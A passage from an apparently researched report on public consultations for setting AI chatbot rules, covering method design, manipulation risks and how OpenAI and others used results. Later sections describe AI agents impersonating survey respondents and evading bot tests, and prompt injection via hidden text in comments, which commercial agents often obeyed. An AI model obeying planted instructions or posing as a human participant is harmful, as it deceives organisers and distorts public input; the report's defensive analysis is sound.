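2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks about choices in their own life and what they paid attention to.
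3. GPT-4 writes a "values card", which lists those things under a title. The participant can ask for changes, and software merges cards that mean the same.
4. The participant reads three stories, also by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser.
5. Where a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.

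The arrows form the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links, then identifies the winning values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D also gets credit for A's win over B. A card can therefore rank first without being the most common, whereas Polis ranks statements only by how widely people already agree with them.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, balanced by age, sex and politics, who took a median of 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. The team also ran two Polis conversations with 300 people each for comparison, and its method scored higher on every relevant question about trust and representation. Lowe did most of his work on the project while a researcher at OpenAI.

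The team also believes the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people voted, but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. This is thin evidence, because the value came up in only 22% of those interviews, or about 13 people, and the test covered one value on one question.

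A larger weakness is that GPT-4 writes each story so that the change of values looks like growth. People may vote yes because the second value is wiser or because the story is persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would give half the participants a story with the same two values in the opposite order. If both versions won a majority, the arrows would be weak evidence of which value is wiser.

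In one interview that the team published in full, a woman began by saying that abortion was murder, and GPT-4 turned her answers into a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructed ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could accept this only for Christians. GPT-4 replied that the card concerned its conversations with her, not with everyone, although the graph is meant to shape a model that everyone uses. She repeated her condition, and GPT-4 thanked her and closed the interview without showing her a new card. The researchers present the case as a success in getting past ideology, but her consent seems to rest on a misunderstanding.

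Their evidence that the values carry over to new situations is also ambiguous. When participants judged whether a card was wise for their question, they said yes 38.3% of the time for cards written for a different question and 38.2% of the time for cards written for that question. The cards may capture values that apply widely, or they may be too general to guide a chatbot's answer to a particular question.

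Klingefjord and colleagues left model training for later work, suggesting that raters or another model could score a chatbot's answers by how well they follow the winning card for each situation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on the method, praises it for filtering out slogans but says the main challenge ahead is bringing such theories into AI systems and institutions. Anthropic's exercise used cruder input but produced a model that people could test.

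### Collective Dialogues: clauses that each group supports

The Collective Dialogues team wrote actual policies. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, developed guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Konya works at Remesh, whose platform hosted the discussions. Each run took about two weeks:

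1. Between 250 and 300 Americans learn about the issue, write answers to open questions and vote on each other's answers.
2. Software picks the answers with the broadest support, and GPT-4 turns them into 30 to 40 clauses. Staff choose between 7 and 15.
3. Experts, such as doctors, correct the draft.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people criticises it, and staff revise it again.
5. About 1,000 people read the result, along with arguments for and against it, and vote.

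Each participant sees only a fraction of the answers, so a model predicts the missing votes. The software then measures broad support by the least enthusiastic group:

bridging agreement = the lowest share of agreement in any group

The groups are demographic, such as men, Republicans or people over 55. Polis groups people by how they vote and multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, which can produce a different winner. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans accept one answer, and 65% of each party accept another. Multiplying gives 0.54 and 0.42, so the first answer wins. Taking each answer's lowest share gives 60% and 65%, so the second wins.

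| Guidelines | Participants | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% (including women and people without religion) |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% (followers of non-Christian religions) |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% (Republicans) |

The team's headline cost of around $10,000 a run covers only recruiting participants, not the staff who wrote the questions, selected the clauses and edited the drafts.

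The clauses are more specific than most statements that do well on Polis. One barred assistants from producing fake news reports about a war, and another required them to trust medical journals over drug companies when the two conflict. Expertise sometimes reduced support, however. Doctors had asked for a ranking of sources, with medical societies' guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last. In the medical guidelines, 64% backed the resulting clause, while 81% backed one requiring the AI to make clear that it isn't a medical professional. The American public's list for Anthropic had no close match for that requirement. Both exercises asked Americans about chatbots in 2023, so their different results on medical advice probably reflect the questions and the drafting more than a difference in public opinion.

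The support figures are probably too high. In the final vote on medical advice, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a Pew survey that year, and 26% were more concerned than excited, compared with Pew's 52%. In the excited group, 87% supported the guidelines, compared with 54% of the concerned group. Reweighting the answers to match Pew's figures lowers overall support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues made a similar calculation and warned that support could be up to 10 points lower than they had measured.

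The team's test of broad support did not include attitudes to AI. It checked age, gender, religion, race, education and party, and found no group below 70%. If the team had also counted people who worry about AI as a group, the lowest figure in the same data would have been 54%, and Pew found that those people were a majority of the country. Demographic groups are easy to name in advance, but disagreement about AI may not follow them. Organisers should add attitudes to AI to the list, or also look for groups in the votes as Polis does.

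Konya and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. But it judged between 73% and 87% of the pairs unrelated, so the result is weak evidence of the guidelines' quality. The team concedes that it had no objective measure of quality and that staff decisions greatly affected the outcome.

The team's list of future work included a global sample, which Global Dialogues has since attempted on the same platform.

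### OpenAI's lessons and the evidence for them

OpenAI published lessons from the teams' work in January 2024, some supported by figures and others based on what the teams noticed. The best-supported lesson is that people recruited online leaned towards optimism about AI, and that optimists liked the proposed rules more. The Collective Dialogues team measured both.

OpenAI also reported that many teams found public opinion changing frequently, even from day to day. If so, a single consultation would soon be out of date. But OpenAI gave no figures, and ordinary sampling variation could explain the finding. Two random samples of 300 people each can differ by about eight points even when nobody has changed their mind. To show a real change, a team that recruited new people each day would need to find larger swings than that or question the same people repeatedly.

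Changes in participants' views during a session are better documented. The Collective Dialogues team asked participants, before and after, whether the public had useful insights for guiding AI assistants, and the share saying yes rose every time. Support for a policy also rose every time after people voted on its clauses one by one. OpenAI concluded that taking part made people more hopeful about the public's role. That may be right, but the team had no comparison group, and people who have just spent a session giving advice are likely to think the advice is useful.

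Most of the teams reported that they struggled to find people with little internet access on the recruitment platforms. The Philippine news organisation Rappler brought people together in person, but the discussions were still hard to transcribe because speech recognition software worked poorly with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. These reports are credible, since the teams experienced the problems directly, but don't show how much the missing people would have changed the results.

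OpenAI's lesson about polarisation was that a small group with strong opinions makes compromise hard. In every Collective Dialogues session, some people held that it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. OpenAI didn't say how many. Party divisions did not prevent agreement on the team's vaccine guidelines, which won at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, but a majority could still override a few people who cared more.

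Inclusive.AI gave each person a fixed number of tokens to spread over several statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt about each one. This limits the exaggeration that worried the designers of the Habermas Machine, since a person who puts every token on one statement has none left for the others. OpenAI reported, again without giving numbers, that people saw voting methods as more democratic and fair when these showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

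One text can't easily express both consensus and diversity. This lesson rests mostly on logic, though data from the abortion pilot give it some support. People gave the statements matched to them an average rating of 5.31 out of 6, but the average across all ten statements in the survey was only 2.74. The software didn't write any of the ten to please everybody, so a deliberate compromise might have scored higher than 2.74, but it probably wouldn't have reached 5.

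Some participants were nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when organisers used it. In the Collective Dialogues team's surveys, 75% of respondents trusted a process that combined AI with expert editing and a final public vote. Nobody tested a version without the human steps, so the surveys can't show whether those steps increased trust.

Participants also wanted the rules updated regularly as AI develops. A clause calling for this averaged 85% support across the three sets of guidelines, from 74% for medical advice to 92% for wars. OpenAI said it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes.

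## How such processes can be manipulated

The teams OpenAI funded worried mostly about the people they failed to reach. A consultation that can change a chatbot's behaviour or a law may also attract people who take part to distort the result. The organisers and the company that supplies the model can distort it too.

Researchers have shown that AI systems can pose as survey respondents and can change people's minds in conversation. Concerns about strategic voting and hostile comments are based mostly on theory and arithmetic. None of this work documents an attack on a real deliberation about AI. That is weak reassurance, because a successful attack would look like genuine public opinion, and because the exercises so far have decided too little to attract attackers.

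### AI systems that answer as people

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys as an invented person. Each persona has an age, income, education and home state drawn from census proportions, and the program remembers its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. Across 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. On a question where humans were supposed to type the number 17 and language models the first digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time. Westwood also found that it would follow an instruction to push a poll in a chosen direction. Because each trial used a new persona, one operator could in principle pose as many different respondents.

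To find out how common AI agents are among survey respondents, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests into one survey (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*). They ran it on seven platforms and with 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the in-person participants failed and that commercial AI agents failed more than 40% of the time.

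| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

Participants from Prolific, which recruits for Global Dialogues, did not differ significantly from the people tested in person. Failing a test doesn't prove that a respondent was an AI, since people at home also look up answers and paste text.

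*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports much lower rates. Its researchers used a different check on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk, but 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like conventional bots than language models. Prolific built the detection tool and paid for the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), though an outside specialist, Natalia Pinzón, called the work rigorous. In a letter that the journal PNAS rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat by conflating separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The trend is less reassuring, since Robinson writes in *The Bots Have Arrived* that the panel company CloudResearch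 has now detected fully autonomous agents on its platforms, a few months after he reported finding none.

Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all their tests and could practise on the survey. It evaded every test it faced, but it took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person. It also cost $6.23 a survey when participants earned $1, so anyone running it for the fee would lose money. A company or campaign that wanted to change the result could still find it worthwhile. At that price, 1,000 false participants cost about $6,200, less than the Collective Dialogues team paid to recruit 1,600 real ones. On panels where few respondents failed the tests, such as Prolific, the enrolment checks seem to stop anyone from launching many agents at once, but a consultation with an open link has no enrolment.

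If real opinion on a rule is split evenly and every fake participant votes in favour, measured support is 53% when 6% of participants are fake and about 70% when 41% are. These are worst cases, since most fake respondents today want money and are not trying to push a position.

Fake respondents can shift a result even when nobody intends to manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, a question close to those a deliberation on AI rules would ask. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. Some of the flagged respondents may have been real people who use AI for surveys and see nothing wrong with it, in which case removing them also removed a real opinion.

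Fraud doesn't require AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people abroad, some of whom know little English, fill in surveys for money and buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker numbers.

Real participants also use AI to do part of the work. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Using AI this way usually isn't an attack, but it probably harms a deliberation more than a survey, because a deliberation is supposed to collect people's own reasons.

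### Proving that participants are people

Most research platforms ask for very little proof that a participant is human, according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*. Checking identity documents makes it much harder for one person to register many times, but it excludes people without documents and puts off people who don't want their name linked to a political opinion. It also can't stop a verified person from selling an account or letting a chatbot answer.

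Some checks for bots don't require participants to give their names. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) proposes showing participants a number that is visible only when the image moves. In a trial, 99.5% of 182 people read the number, and none of the advanced models tested could. The test would exclude blind participants unless organisers offered an alternative, and newer models may learn to pass it.

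Organisers can also record participants' keystrokes, which *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends along with giving clear rules about AI and asking participants whether they used it. Recording keystrokes is a form of surveillance, and it could flag someone who dictates answers because of a disability. Simply blocking copy and paste made the data worse on Mechanical Turk.

Keeping the tests secret also helps, though it makes the process less open. The only agent that beat all the tests it faced was the one whose designer knew them, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests. An organiser who publishes the full method before a consultation loses this protection. Publishing it after voting closes would be a fair compromise, though the organiser would then need new tests for the next round.

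Lotteries avoid much of the problem, because an AI can't volunteer for a sample whose members the organisers pick. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the threat is substantially greater where respondents can opt in, and close to nonexistent in face-to-face interviews. Someone invited online can still let an AI answer for them. Lotteries are also slow and expensive, so a company that wants public views within two weeks will be tempted to use an opt-in panel.

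### Organised voting

An organised group can distort a result by having its real members vote under their own names, and identity checks do not prevent this. It happens in open consultations, as in Fishkin's example of marijuana topping the agenda during two wars.

Because Polis looks for support in every opinion group, it resists a simple majority campaign but lets a small bloc veto a statement. Take 1,000 participants in two groups of 500, with 80% of each group in favour of a rule. Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now 50 organised people join and all vote against it:

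- If the software adds them to one of the existing groups, agreement there falls to 400 out of 550, or 73%, and the score falls to 0.58.
- If they vote alike on enough other statements to form a group of their own, that group's estimated agreement is 1/52, and the score falls to about 0.01.

In both cases 76% of all participants still support the rule. The formula has no way to separate a campaign from a genuine minority.

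Zaghouani's blueprint has a similar weakness. He limits how often participants may challenge a clause, so that nobody can flood the system, but he gives people in small opinion groups a larger allowance. Each participant gets 3 + 2 × (1 − their group's share of participants) challenges, which is 4.9 in a group with 5% of participants and 3.8 in a group with 60%. A bloc that posed as a small opinion group would gain influence.

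Random selection is the best defence here too. Where the invitation has to be open, organisers can publish overall support beside the consensus score, recalculate the score without any group that looks coordinated, or set a minimum size for a group to count. Each of these steps gives staff more discretion, and a minimum size also takes the veto away from small minorities that are not manipulating the process.

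### Overstating one's view

Participants can also misreport how strongly they feel. Suppose four people rate a draft rule 7 out of 10 and a fifth honestly rates it 4. The average is 6.4. If the fifth person says 0 instead, the average drops to 5.6, which might be enough to defeat the rule. The median, or middle rating, is 7 either way. In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues recommend this general approach, which they call robust aggregation, to limit the damage from outliers and prediction errors. The drawback is that the median would also stay at 7 if the fifth person's 0 were sincere.

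Rankings stop people from exaggerating the strength of their preferences, since nobody can put an option lower than last, but people can still rank strategically. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, as long as at least three options can win and no single person always gets their first choice. Under any such rule, there is at least one situation in which somebody gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

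The Habermas Machine uses such a rule, the Schulze method. Suppose nine people choose among three statements: chatbots may give medical advice with a warning (A), they may explain symptoms but must leave diagnosis to a doctor (B), or they should refuse medical questions (C).

| People | Honest ranking | What the A supporters could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four | A, B, C | Submit A, C, B |
| Three | B, A, C | – |
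| Two | C, B, A | – |

Suppose nine people rank three statements, A, B and C. If everyone ranks honestly, B wins, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2. If the four A supporters falsely put B last, C beats B by 6 to 3, while A still beats C by 7 to 2 and B still beats A by 5 to 4. Each statement now loses to one other, so the Schulze method disregards the narrowest win, B's over A, and A wins.

The trick can backfire. If the three B supporters expect it and rank A last in response, C beats A by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3. The group then endorses C, the ban on medical answers, which seven of its nine members like least.

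The theorem proves only that such openings exist, not how often they arise, how many people will notice them or how much worse the outcome will be. Using one requires a fair idea of how everybody else will vote. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote in private and never read each other's opinions, so they had little basis for predicting the votes, and with hundreds of participants one person's ranking would rarely change the result. The risk is greater when an organised group knows the likely split from an opinion poll.

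The theorem applies directly to the rankings that participants submit themselves. In the machine's simulated elections, a model predicts the rankings from people's written opinions, so a participant who wanted to manipulate the result would have to write a more extreme opinion than they hold. An experiment could measure how well this works by asking some members of each group to exaggerate.

An agree-or-disagree vote on a single statement has only two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and people do best by voting honestly if the vote affects nothing else. On Polis, however, votes also determine how participants are grouped. A fixed-length list creates another incentive to vote dishonestly. If only the top few dozen ideas get in, someone who badly wants one borderline rule can help it by voting against other borderline rules they mildly like. This works only for people who know the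 limit beforehand, which is a reason not to announce it.

### Choices that belong to the organisers

Organisers have more power over the result than any participant, and can use it without breaking any rules. Huang and colleagues admit that merging, rewording and selecting statements gave them "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that are all defensible but lead to different results.

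Organisers can steer a process through the wording of its question. "How should chatbots give medical advice?", for example, assumes that they should give it. Seed statements can also steer it by showing early participants what kind of answer is normal. In the Anthropic exercise, the organisers labelled possible seeds by type, such as promoting good behaviour, avoiding bad behaviour or being controversial, and kept a fairly even spread. This guards against accidental bias, but the same people still wrote all the seeds. An advisory committee of people with opposing views, like the one that checks the briefing for a Deliberative Poll, would be a stronger safeguard but would add weeks to the process.

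Moderation and the cut-off score can change the outcome without anyone touching a vote. Suppose a conversation about chatbots ends with two opinion groups and these five statements at the top:

| The chatbot should… | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 95% | 94% | 0.893 |
| Protect users' privacy | 92% | 90% | 0.828 |
| Say when it is unsure | 88% | 86% | 0.757 |
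| Send anyone with symptoms to a doctor | 90% | 80% | 0.720 |
| Give medical advice when no doctor is available | 84% | 84% | 0.706 |

At 0.723, the cut-off Anthropic's exercise used, the first three statements pass and the rules don't mention medicine. Lowering the cut-off to 0.71 adds the cautious medical rule, and lowering it to 0.70 adds a second medical rule that is in tension with the first.

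Suppose the organisers decide on exactly four rules, and a cautious rule on medical advice takes the last place. If a moderator removes it, perhaps for being too close to another statement about doctors, the next rule in line, a permissive one, replaces it. The public's apparent view on medical advice has then reversed, though the moderator may have acted in good faith. Moderators in the Anthropic exercise removed about three-quarters of all submissions, so there were many opportunities for effects like this.

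Huang and colleagues mention an alternative without a cut-off. Anthropic could have kept every statement and sampled each one during training in proportion to its score. A small change in a statement's score would then change the model slightly, rather than determine whether the statement became a rule. The drawback is that unpopular statements, including the one that scored 0.04, would keep some influence.

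The main defence against manipulation by organisers is to publish everything, which Huang and colleagues largely did. An error in their table of merged statements shows that people also need to check what is published. The principle on accepting people of all races, religions and backgrounds appears beside two statements about asking users for clarification, evidently copied from another row, so anyone who wants to trace that principle to the public's words has to go back to the raw data.

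A second team could apply the same written criteria to the original submissions without seeing the first team's list. Rules on both lists probably reflect the votes, while the rest depend on somebody's judgement. This roughly doubles the staff time.

Openness also conflicts with privacy. Votes linked to age, religion and region can identify people, and Huang and colleagues decided against a demographic breakdown partly for that reason. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the cut-off favoured one party's voters. Announcing the cut-off in advance would stop organisers from choosing it to suit the result, but it would also help people vote strategically.

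### Hostile text inside comments

A comment can contain text that looks like an instruction to the language model summarising it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Someone might use this to make a summary emphasise one position or leave out another. Zaghouani lists prompt injection among the threats that a deliberation system must withstand, but he presents a design without test results.

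The closest demonstration comes from the survey research by Zhang and colleagues, who used transparent text that people couldn't see to ask for a specific and unlikely answer. Commercial AI agents followed these instructions often enough that two versions of this test were among the five effective ones. Those agents were completing a survey, not summarising a consultation, and a developer can build a summariser that is less likely to follow hidden instructions. An attack on a summary of public comments is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't demonstrate one.

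Instructions hidden in comments can't affect a standard Polis conversation, because no model reads the statements. Where a model does read them, organisers can run several models and compare the reports, since a hidden instruction that works on one may fail on another. They can also leave out one batch of comments at a time, rerun the summary and check whether the conclusions change more than they should. With 10,000 comments in batches of 100, this takes 100 extra runs, and a person has to review the unusual results. Publishing the comments would let outsiders search for hidden instructions, but some people would then say less.

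### A slanted mediator and the power of persuasion

The company behind a model could also make it favour one side, or the model could do so without anyone intending it. The evidence of slant in deliberation tools is mild. Claude's votes on the Bowling Green statements were closer to the more progressive group's, and the Habermas Machine's own test found no clear link between slanted statements and changes in opinion.

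Experiments on open persuasion suggest how much an AI system could shift people's views if it tried. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the three on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first of these three lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

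AI moved people about 13 points further than the non-political chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and earned more if they did well. In the experiment on donations, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers did. AI persuaded 48% of the people who initially opposed its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

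AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

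These systems were instructed to persuade, whereas a mediator is supposed to be neutral. A group statement from the Habermas Machine averages 126 words, too short for 37 claims, so its influence is probably well below 13 points. The AI assistants that Tessler and colleagues propose for answering participants' questions are more like the persuasive systems, because they would hold long private conversations. Participants might also be less guarded with an assistant they think is impartial, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test. AI's persuasive advantage over humans was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and most people know little about regulating AI.

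When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Organisers of deliberations usually count opinions at the end of the session, when any influence is strongest. Asking participants again a few months later would show which changes lasted, but it would delay the result, and some people wouldn't reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a text as AI-written hasn't been found to make it less persuasive, though labels are honest and easy to add. They add that suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An AI company that mediates a debate about its own regulation has an obvious motive to do so. The organisers could choose a model from a supplier with no stake in the question, but every large developer has a stake in AI rules.

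A better test of the mediator's influence would assign groups at random to human mediators or to AI mediators built on different companies' models. If opinions moved in different directions under different mediators, the organisers would know the mediator was responsible. If they moved the same way under all the models but not under the human mediators, the models might share a slant. This test needs many more participants, and even then a small difference between mediators would be hard to detect.

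## What companies and governments did with the results

Companies and governments that sponsor a consultation usually keep the right to ignore its results. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much of that right a sponsor has given up. The scale is modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and it tracks how far control has passed from a company or government to a process in which members of the public have an equal say.

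| Level | What the public process does | Example: a company's rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when the sponsor asks and on a question the sponsor chose | The company interprets the public's recommendations and writes the rules |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | The company adopts the public's rules unless it amends or vetoes them by criteria or a procedure fixed beforehand |
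| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company adopts the rules unless a procedure set up earlier finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | A binding process begins whenever the company is about to deploy a certain kind of model |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies, which check one another, also decide when and how such processes run |

In most of the cases below, the main question is whether the sponsor moved from L1 to L2. An L1 sponsor can adopt every recommendation or none and keep the same rating, so the level describes formal power rather than actual influence. An L2 sponsor can still reject recommendations, but only on grounds it set before seeing them. Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's 2023 experiment as a move from L0 to L1. They say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, reword, accept and reject the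 public's statements.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding commitment could lock the sponsor into a bad decision if the process is weak in other ways. Ovadya and colleagues list 13 other qualities to check, including whether participants are representative and well informed and whether the sponsor has the legal means to bind itself.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has power and representativeness in separate places. Its Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues rate L4, though the Board's advice on wider policy is only L1. Meta did not design the Board to represent the public. Its Community Forums, which it developed with Stanford, do aim to be representative and have dealt with AI, but they only inform policies and product decisions, so they are L1 too. The body with binding power therefore doesn't represent the public,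 and the body that tries to represent the public has no binding power. The L1 rating leaves open whether a forum has ever changed a product. (Two of the framework's authors worked at Meta.)

The next table places each case on the scale. The ratings for Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta come from Ovadya and colleagues, and the rest are based on their definitions. A dash means that no specific change appears in the accounts cited in this section.

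| Case | Date of input | Question | What the sponsor adopted | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | One clause, for training a deployed model, by 2025 | L0 to L1 |
| Anthropic's new constitution | Before January 2026 | Comments from invited reviewers | – | L0 |
| Meta's Community Forums | By 2024 | AI, among other subjects | – | L1 |
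| Taiwan | 23 March 2024 | How should platforms use AI against false information? | – | L1 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Published August 2025 | Which of four chatbot answers is best? | Clearer wording on political content, announced 27 August 2025 | L1 |
| Engaged California | From 7 May 2026 | How will AI affect work, and what should the state do? | An order on 21 May 2026 to use the findings where practicable | L1 |
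| Citizens' track at the UN | Campaign under way in 2026 | Should citizens have a place in the UN's talks on AI? | – | L0 |

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published more than the other sponsors about how it went from the public's answers to its own decision. Its Collective Alignment team, which it announced on 16 January 2024 according to Silicon Republic, grew out of the grant programme. The team set out to influence the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

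In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, the company said that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some of its changes. That is too general to check. The study it published on 27 August 2025 was much more specific, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI prepared prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, with four possible replies to each.
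2. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked the replies to between five and 20 prompts each and explained their choices. They had to read English but could write in their own language.
3. A language model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, read the Spec and ranked the same replies.
4. Where people and the ranker disagreed, a researcher or another model proposed changes to the Spec.
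5. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or refused the proposals.

In step 4, the researcher inferred from one conversation that people wanted a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference, but it can process comments from a million people, far more than a researcher could read.

People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agree with the Spec. The test doesn't quite show this, because participants never read the Spec and were instead compared with a model applying it. OpenAI concedes that this model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It might therefore have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. Running the ranker without the Spec would show how much of the agreement depends on it. If the 80% counts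 pairs of replies, random guessing would score 50%.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, quotes an adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

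Under the old wording, a model might have refused to write a speech criticising a named mayor because a speech about one mayor isn't "general". The new wording clearly allows the speech, though it still doesn't allow a letter tailored to the fears of one pensioner. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected that proposal because of the risk of targeting individual voters on a large scale.

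The change to the Model Spec's political wording can be traced to public input because OpenAI published the participants' responses, its method and its decisions. It said the new wording would appear in the next release. The concession was small, because OpenAI distinguishes changes of principle from clarifications, where people wanted something that already fitted the Spec's principles, and this was a clarification. Participants showed OpenAI how its rule could be misread, but OpenAI didn't have to change its mind about what the rule should be.

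OpenAI's objection to tailored political content is reasonable, because someone ranking four replies to one request has no particular reason to imagine the same tool writing ten million different letters to voters. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each behaviour in isolation, for example erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. But OpenAI designed the task that way, then rejected participants' answer because of a consideration the task had left out. If participants had first heard from experts on political targeting, as they would in a Deliberative Poll, and still supported tailored political content, their view would have been harder to dismiss.

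The number of people per prompt was also small. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, reports that 986 prompts remained after cleaning, with an average of about 17 people for each. A 60 to 40 split among 17 people has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so a sound proposal has to draw on a pattern across many prompts.

### Erotica and the trouble with dates

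A large share of participants also favoured letting consenting adults generate erotica. OpenAI postponed this in August 2025, saying that it needed more research and product work. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for verified adults, planned for the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI later shelved it.

OpenAI might have announced the feature without the survey, so those two dates alone don't show that the survey worked. According to OwnYourAI, the participants' preference matched a position that OpenAI already held. Despite the public support, OpenAI put the feature on indefinite hold in 2026 to concentrate on products for businesses, after some executives and investors had raised concerns, Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo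 para adultos* (2026).

### Which rules the public can reach

OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. Users can override defaults such as tone, but not the hard rules, which mostly cover catastrophic risks, physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to bypass the levels of authority. In its 2025 study, OpenAI said public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority.

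By Ovadya and colleagues' criteria, the public has the least influence over hard rules, where the case for giving it some is strongest. They see the strongest case for public decisions where the effects fall on third parties, people can't easily opt out, and the stakes justify the cost. Someone who dislikes the default tone can change it with a sentence, but nobody can opt out of a hard rule, and third parties can't opt out of the effects if it is too weak.

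The 1,000 people who ranked chatbot answers online for this study didn't know enough to set rules on catastrophic risk, as OpenAI could point out. That is a reason to make the process better informed, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out. A citizens' assembly with expert witnesses could at least consider how cautious a model should be when a request might be dangerous but probably isn't.

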